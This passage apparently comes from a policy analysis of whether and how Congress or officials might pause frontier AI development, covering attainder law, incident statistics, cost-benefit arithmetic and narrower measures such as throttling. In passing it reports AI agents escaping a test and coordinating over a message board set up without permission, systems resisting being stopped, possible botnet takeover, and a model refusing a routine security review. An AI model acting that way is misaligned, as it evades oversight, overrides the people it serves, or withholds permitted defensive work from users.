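A pause that named one company could also be challenged under Article I's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identified person or group without a trial. Naming someone does not by itself make a law invalid. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because only his papers needed urgent protection.

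To decide whether a law is punishment, courts ask whether it resembles historical punishments such as banishment or a ban on practicing a profession, whether it reasonably serves another purpose, and whether Congress intended to punish. The 2024 law named ByteDance and TikTok. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the appeals court in Washington rejected every constitutional challenge, including an attainder claim. The Supreme Court limited its review to free speech, so it did not decide the attainder claim.

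Companies occasionally win challenges under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish specific parties without a trial. In 2002 a federal appeals court in New York struck down a state law that barred the utility Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the costs of a nuclear plant's shutdown, because it concluded that the legislature was punishing the company for its conduct. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban protects corporations.

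The model statute should easily survive a bill of attainder challenge, even if only four or five companies can afford a run above 10^26 operations, because it applies to anyone who crosses the threshold, regardless of past misconduct. A law that barred OpenAI from training for a year because of the July breach would be much riskier, especially if its sponsors said that the company deserved it. Congress could reduce the risk by halting only the kind of system involved in the breach and letting OpenAI resume once it had fixed the fault. A rule covering any developer whose agents escape a test would be safer still, with an agency deciding whether OpenAI's agents had done so.

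## Whether a pause should be the first response to an AI crisis

Congress could probably enact a short pause on large training runs lawfully, but doing so could still be a mistake. In the first days of a crisis, officials know little about the cause, and they usually have less disruptive measures available, such as blocking one use of a model. Almost everyone would shut down an agent that was attacking a hospital. Stopping every developer's next training run would not help the hospital, so it needs a further argument.

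### Harm that outruns legislation

Supporters of pausing early argue that officials can lift a needless pause, at some cost in money and time, but nobody can reverse an engineered epidemic or call back an AI system that has spread across the internet. Bernie Sanders made this argument when he told the Senate he would "rather be safe than sorry." Connor Leahy of ControlAI makes a narrower point in a statement published by Ted Lieu's office. He argues that when AI systems threaten national security, the government "must have the power to shut them down." Someone could agree with Leahy and still want officials to try something milder first.

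Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. He wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together while the industry works out how to develop AI safely. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. He argued that people who want AI's benefits have to avoid its dangers first.

The case for speed comes partly from Amodei (2026), who opposes a general pause. *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes Congress as slow. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. After the Hugging Face breach, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet," a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that in September 2026,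 so the danger could arrive between March and September 2027. This is one executive's worry, not a measurement, but few laws pass that quickly.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people would die during a long pause who could have been saved. This is a serious argument against stopping AI development for years, but a much weaker one against a 30-day halt or a pause on training that lets medical researchers keep using existing models.

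Some advocates think officials should order a pause well before the danger is obvious. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. A pause that starts when models are already highly capable would therefore leave little time to catch a company or country that ignored it. But an earlier pause also stops more harmless models on weaker evidence.

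### What 1,213 AI incidents show about stopping

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had set in advance. He excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm.

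Perez counts a system as stopped only if someone halted it before it did harm. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the child was already hurt. The 80 percent figure therefore includes systems that someone later fixed or withdrew.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. Companies made the decision themselves in 76, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and an automatic cutoff inside the system worked in 32.

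Perez also asked what had prevented a stop in the 972 cases without one. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but required something that was missing, either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases).

The pattern reverses for AI agents. Among agent incidents where something was missing, it was authority in only 14 percent and technology in the rest. For physical harms, the share missing authority was 20 percent. A new law that lets an official order a shutdown would therefore do little about an escaped agent unless someone had already built a control that worked on it.

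These figures support giving someone the power to stop particular systems. They are much weaker evidence for pausing frontier AI, because most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes, defamation and biased classification, which a ban on new training runs would not have stopped. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agents, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped. Perez coded whether a stop was feasible, but not whether its benefits would have outweighed its harms.

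The classifications are uncertain too. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two AI models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of cases. The split between cases that lacked authority and cases that lacked technology depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes as a legal problem. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably omits many stops that worked before anyone noticed.

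### Time to investigate and time to legislate

A halt can give investigators time to find the fault. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded Boeing's 787. It let airlines fly the plane again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, even though the accident investigation had not finished.

The first explanation of an AI incident may also be wrong. Early accounts of the July breach described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports published on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, showed that many agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up without permission. A law written in the first week might have addressed the wrong problem. But the investigators reached their findings without an industry-wide pause. They needed the agents' records, and an order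 to preserve those records would be far less disruptive than a halt.

A badly planned stop can also cause harm. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the locomotive of an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters cut the fuel and power, as railway instructions directed, which left nothing running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Stopping an AI agent halfway through transferring medical records or payments could likewise leave them in a dangerous state. Cutting power to its computers could also erase evidence in their working memory.

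Advocates hope that a pause already in effect would push lawmakers to act, and Congress does need some pressure. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation was still largely stalled on November 30.

Past pauses have not consistently pushed Congress to legislate. Congress acted within three days of the 1933 bank closure, when the Treasury had a bill ready. The June 2026 halt put pressure on Anthropic rather than Congress, which passed nothing.

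A frightened Congress might also pass a bad pause. The policy analyst Anton Leicht fears a "second best" version that would bind only American companies and omit export controls or limits on internal use of their models. He thinks this would be worse than no pause, according to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which disputes his view. He has a point about internal use, since a pause on public releases alone would let companies keep using their strongest models to build stronger ones. That is a reason to draft the pause carefully before a crisis, but it does not show that every pause would fail.

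### Defenders and customers who lose the model

Critics of the June shutdown argue that it took tools away from the people protecting computer systems. CEPA's account of the Amazon research shows why it was so hard to separate attack from defense. The researchers gave the models code with known and deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code," a request that programmers make every day, so a filter that blocks it will also block much routine repair work.

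Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to a preview of Mythos, and a single release fixed 271 bugs the model had found. Mozilla's chief technology officer gives that figure in an opinion article, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* (Krikorian). He adds that more than 80 security leaders called the June shutdown reckless because it took tools away from defenders while attackers could find comparable abilities elsewhere.

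The harm from those 18 days is hard to measure, and neither CEPA nor Krikorian identifies an attack that succeeded because defenders had lost access to the models. Judging by Krikorian's own numbers, finding bugs was probably not the main difficulty. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and their maintainers had patched 97. Maintainers with that backlog could have stayed busy for 18 days without a new list of bugs, although some would have wanted the model's help writing patches.

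A longer halt would do more damage, and businesses that use a model for everyday work have no backlog to fall back on. Officials could reduce the harm by exempting hospitals and security teams from the start. Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organizations, but only after two weeks. A pause on training would avoid almost all of this harm, because customers would keep the models they already had.

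### Whether users would simply switch

A pause on American hosted models prevents less harm if dangerous users can download a similar model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind proprietary ones on December 3. He took the benchmark score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows until a stronger open-weight model appears.

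The same calculation puts Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on December 1, 177 days behind. Ergo has about the same overall score as Fable 5, and anyone could download it less than six months after the government restricted Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had reported the flaw in Fable 5.

An overall score does not measure hacking ability, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. But other measures give a similar gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate is less favorable to open models than Raschka's.

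Businesses already use open models for serious work. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Customers could therefore switch to such models quickly during a halt. CEPA points out that many Chinese systems have fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so some users would end up with a riskier product.

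Substitution matters most when the danger is misuse. A criminal who wants help with an ordinary cyberattack can switch to an open model the same day. Substitution matters less if officials are worried about a new ability that only one unreleased model has, or about a particular model escaping its developer, because an open model three months behind would not pose the same danger.

House Speaker Mike Johnson applies the same argument to countries. He told reporters in September that a moratorium would make the United States "lose our edge to China," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That concern is also one of Amodei's main reasons for preferring a slowdown to a general pause.

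Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that America's real advantage is hardware. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that it will matter more as AI systems take over research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill or steal.

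Both replies support a short pause or a slowdown better than they support a long halt. A lead of a few months can disappear during an open-ended pause, and an advantage in chips lasts only as long as export controls keep working. But Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might not keep their current pace if American developers stopped.

### Favoritism and hidden incidents

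An official who can stop any model can use that power to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety. The R Street Institute objects that the June order applied to one company already in conflict with the administration, although the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that any later administration could use the power against a company it found inconvenient. Rasser adds that Amazon, a competitor, prompted the shutdown with a private report to a cabinet secretary. In his view, the outcome should not depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number."

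A general moratorium can also favor some companies, even though the same rules apply to all of them. If Congress banned only new frontier training, the leading developers could keep selling their existing models while smaller rivals could not build anything to match them. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits a training moratorium better than it fits the Anthropic proposals he was criticizing. Published criteria and a short time limit would help with both kinds of favoritism. The criteria would let a company show that officials had treated a rival differently, and the time limit would keep any advantage from lasting long.

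Pausing first could also discourage companies from being honest about dangers. If reporting a dangerous test result automatically leads to a shutdown, a company has a strong reason to test less or to describe the result as minor. Heavy penalties for concealment help only if someone eventually finds out. To encourage reporting in aviation, the FAA usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential program run by NASA, though accidents and crimes are excluded. An AI law could partly address the problem in a similar way, by reserving halts for dangers that the company cannot contain and treating a prompt report as a reason for a narrower order.

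### How much delay a training pause buys

Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay will slow progress by two or three days. This assumes that the company's other research continues, and he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. A pause on all frontier research would probably delay progress much more, because that other work would stop too, so the estimate is weaker evidence against pausing than it may seem.

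A shorter restriction can achieve more if it applies repeatedly. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept the rule the whole time AI was speeding up its own development. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, though for that figure Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

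Computing power also accumulates during a pause, a buildup that critics call an overhang. If a developer's computing power doubled every year, for example, then after a 90-day pause it could start a training run about 19 percent larger than the one it had postponed. After a two-year pause, the run could be four times as large. Leicht counts today's small overhang among the reasons AI development is going fairly well.

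A sudden jump after a pause would be dangerous because developers would skip the intermediate models in which people might have noticed a problem. This objection is strong against a pause of years but weak against one of weeks. Regulators could also limit how much larger the first new training runs may be, so that companies would still have to train models of intermediate size.

### A rule for deciding

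A simple test brings these arguments together. Officials should pause only if:

**probability of harm × size of the harm × share the pause would prevent > total cost of the pause**

The harms of a pause include lost business, delayed benefits, attacks that defenders would have stopped with the paused systems, and any extra danger from a later jump in capabilities. Of the factors to weigh, the harm a pause prevents is the easiest to overestimate. A 90-day pause would only delay a disaster from March to June unless someone used the time to repair the model, strengthen defenses or pass a law.

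The numbers in this example are invented. Officials receive a warning that a model might contribute to a $500 billion disaster, and such warnings prove right 2 percent of the time. A 90-day pause would prevent 60 percent of the harm and cost $4 billion.

| Invented case | Probability | Share prevented | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day pause | 2% | 60% | $6 billion | $4 billion |
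| Same pause, but many users switch | 2% | 30% | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Same pause, but less reliable warnings | 1% | 60% | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| Access for approved users only | 2% | 40% | $4 billion | $1 billion |

The pause passes the test in the first row. It fails if half of its effect disappears because users switch to other models, or if warnings are right only half as often. Restricting access prevents less harm than the full pause, but it is the better choice because its benefit exceeds its cost by $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the pause. Officials who only asked whether a pause passed the test would miss this better option.

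Pausing after every warning can be worth the cost even if most warnings are false. If 2 out of 100 warnings are real, pausing for 90 days each time would cost $400 billion and prevent two disasters that would have done $600 billion of harm. But if only 1 percent are real, officials would have to pause 200 times to prevent the same two disasters, at a cost of $800 billion.

A short first halt changes this arithmetic much more than a better forecast of the harm would. Suppose officials halt the model for three days after each of the 100 warnings, and investigators clear 90 of the 98 false ones in that time. Only 10 halts then continue for the full 90 days. If each day of a halt costs the same, the total falls from $400 billion to $52 billion. Even if investigators also wrongly cleared one of the two real warnings, this policy would be about $50 billion better than pausing for 90 days every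 time.

Nobody knows the values of these factors for a frontier model, and the test is least useful for human extinction. If someone treats extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would justify a pause. But the same reasoning would rule out the pause if there were a similar chance that it would let a more reckless developer take the lead. Lifland and Amodei both take catastrophe seriously but disagree mainly about which of these effects is larger, and treating extinction as even worse cannot settle that disagreement.

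Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan requires a government willing to negotiate, which an official may not have in the first week of an emergency.

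### Narrower measures to try first

**Throttling** can mean slowing a running system, for example by limiting how many copies of an agent run at once, so that people can follow what they are doing. It can also mean slowing research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move most of that power away from research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on this research, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of runaway AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to put more lasting controls in place.

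It is unclear where the computing power for extra safety research should come from. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of computing power rises from 19 to 51 percent as capability research shrinks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a case for taking it from customers' share. In his economic model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research cut the chance by less than one further percentage point. The starting risks are assumptions, not forecasts, and the finding depends on how quickly safety research produces results. If extra safety research achieves little, slowing capability research is the safer choice.

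Another option is to let companies use only older models in their own research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds this about as good as capping the computing power used for AI research, with a slight preference for the cap. A cap slows research immediately, while the restriction to older models has more effect over the long term. The post recommends combining them if politics allows.

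**Limits on particular uses** leave most customers unaffected. In December 2023, US regulators recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, but the cars stayed on the road. Tesla sent them a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions. An AI company could similarly block one kind of request or turn off an agent's access to payments. Such limits work well when officials know which use is dangerous and the developer can recognize it, but poorly when a model hides what it does.

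Restricted access keeps a model available to people with an urgent need for it, such as security teams, while the developer repairs it. It prevents less misuse than a full halt because an approved user's account can be stolen or lent. It also lets officials favor some applicants over others, so officials should publish the criteria for approval.

A **short halt that lapses unless justified** suits cases where officials cannot yet tell how serious the danger is. Rasser proposes a new agency that could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and issue a temporary order. It would then have 30 days to publish a written decision. The government would have to prove its case, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency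 order.

Three days is very little time to evaluate a frontier model, but the agency would only have to check one specific claim against tests it had already run. CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has completed more than 40 evaluations. However, it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Without more staff and money, the agency would often miss the 72-hour deadline, and officials would have to either let the order lapse or extend it on weak evidence.

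Developers could prepare some of these responses in advance. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of dangerous-capability tests would pause certain research and notify the others, which would pause related work too. All of them could resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. A private agreement to do this would risk violating antitrust law, but a statute could require it.

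When an agent is spreading between computers or resisting its operators, officials should shut it down first and decide afterward whether the danger extends to other models. They should not work through these measures in order, because throttling and use limits may depend on software that the agent can reach, and every hour of delay could make it harder to contain. A training run is usually less urgent because it takes weeks or months. Officials would normally have time for a 72-hour review, during which they could require the developer to keep the unfinished model off outside networks and out of the developer's own research.
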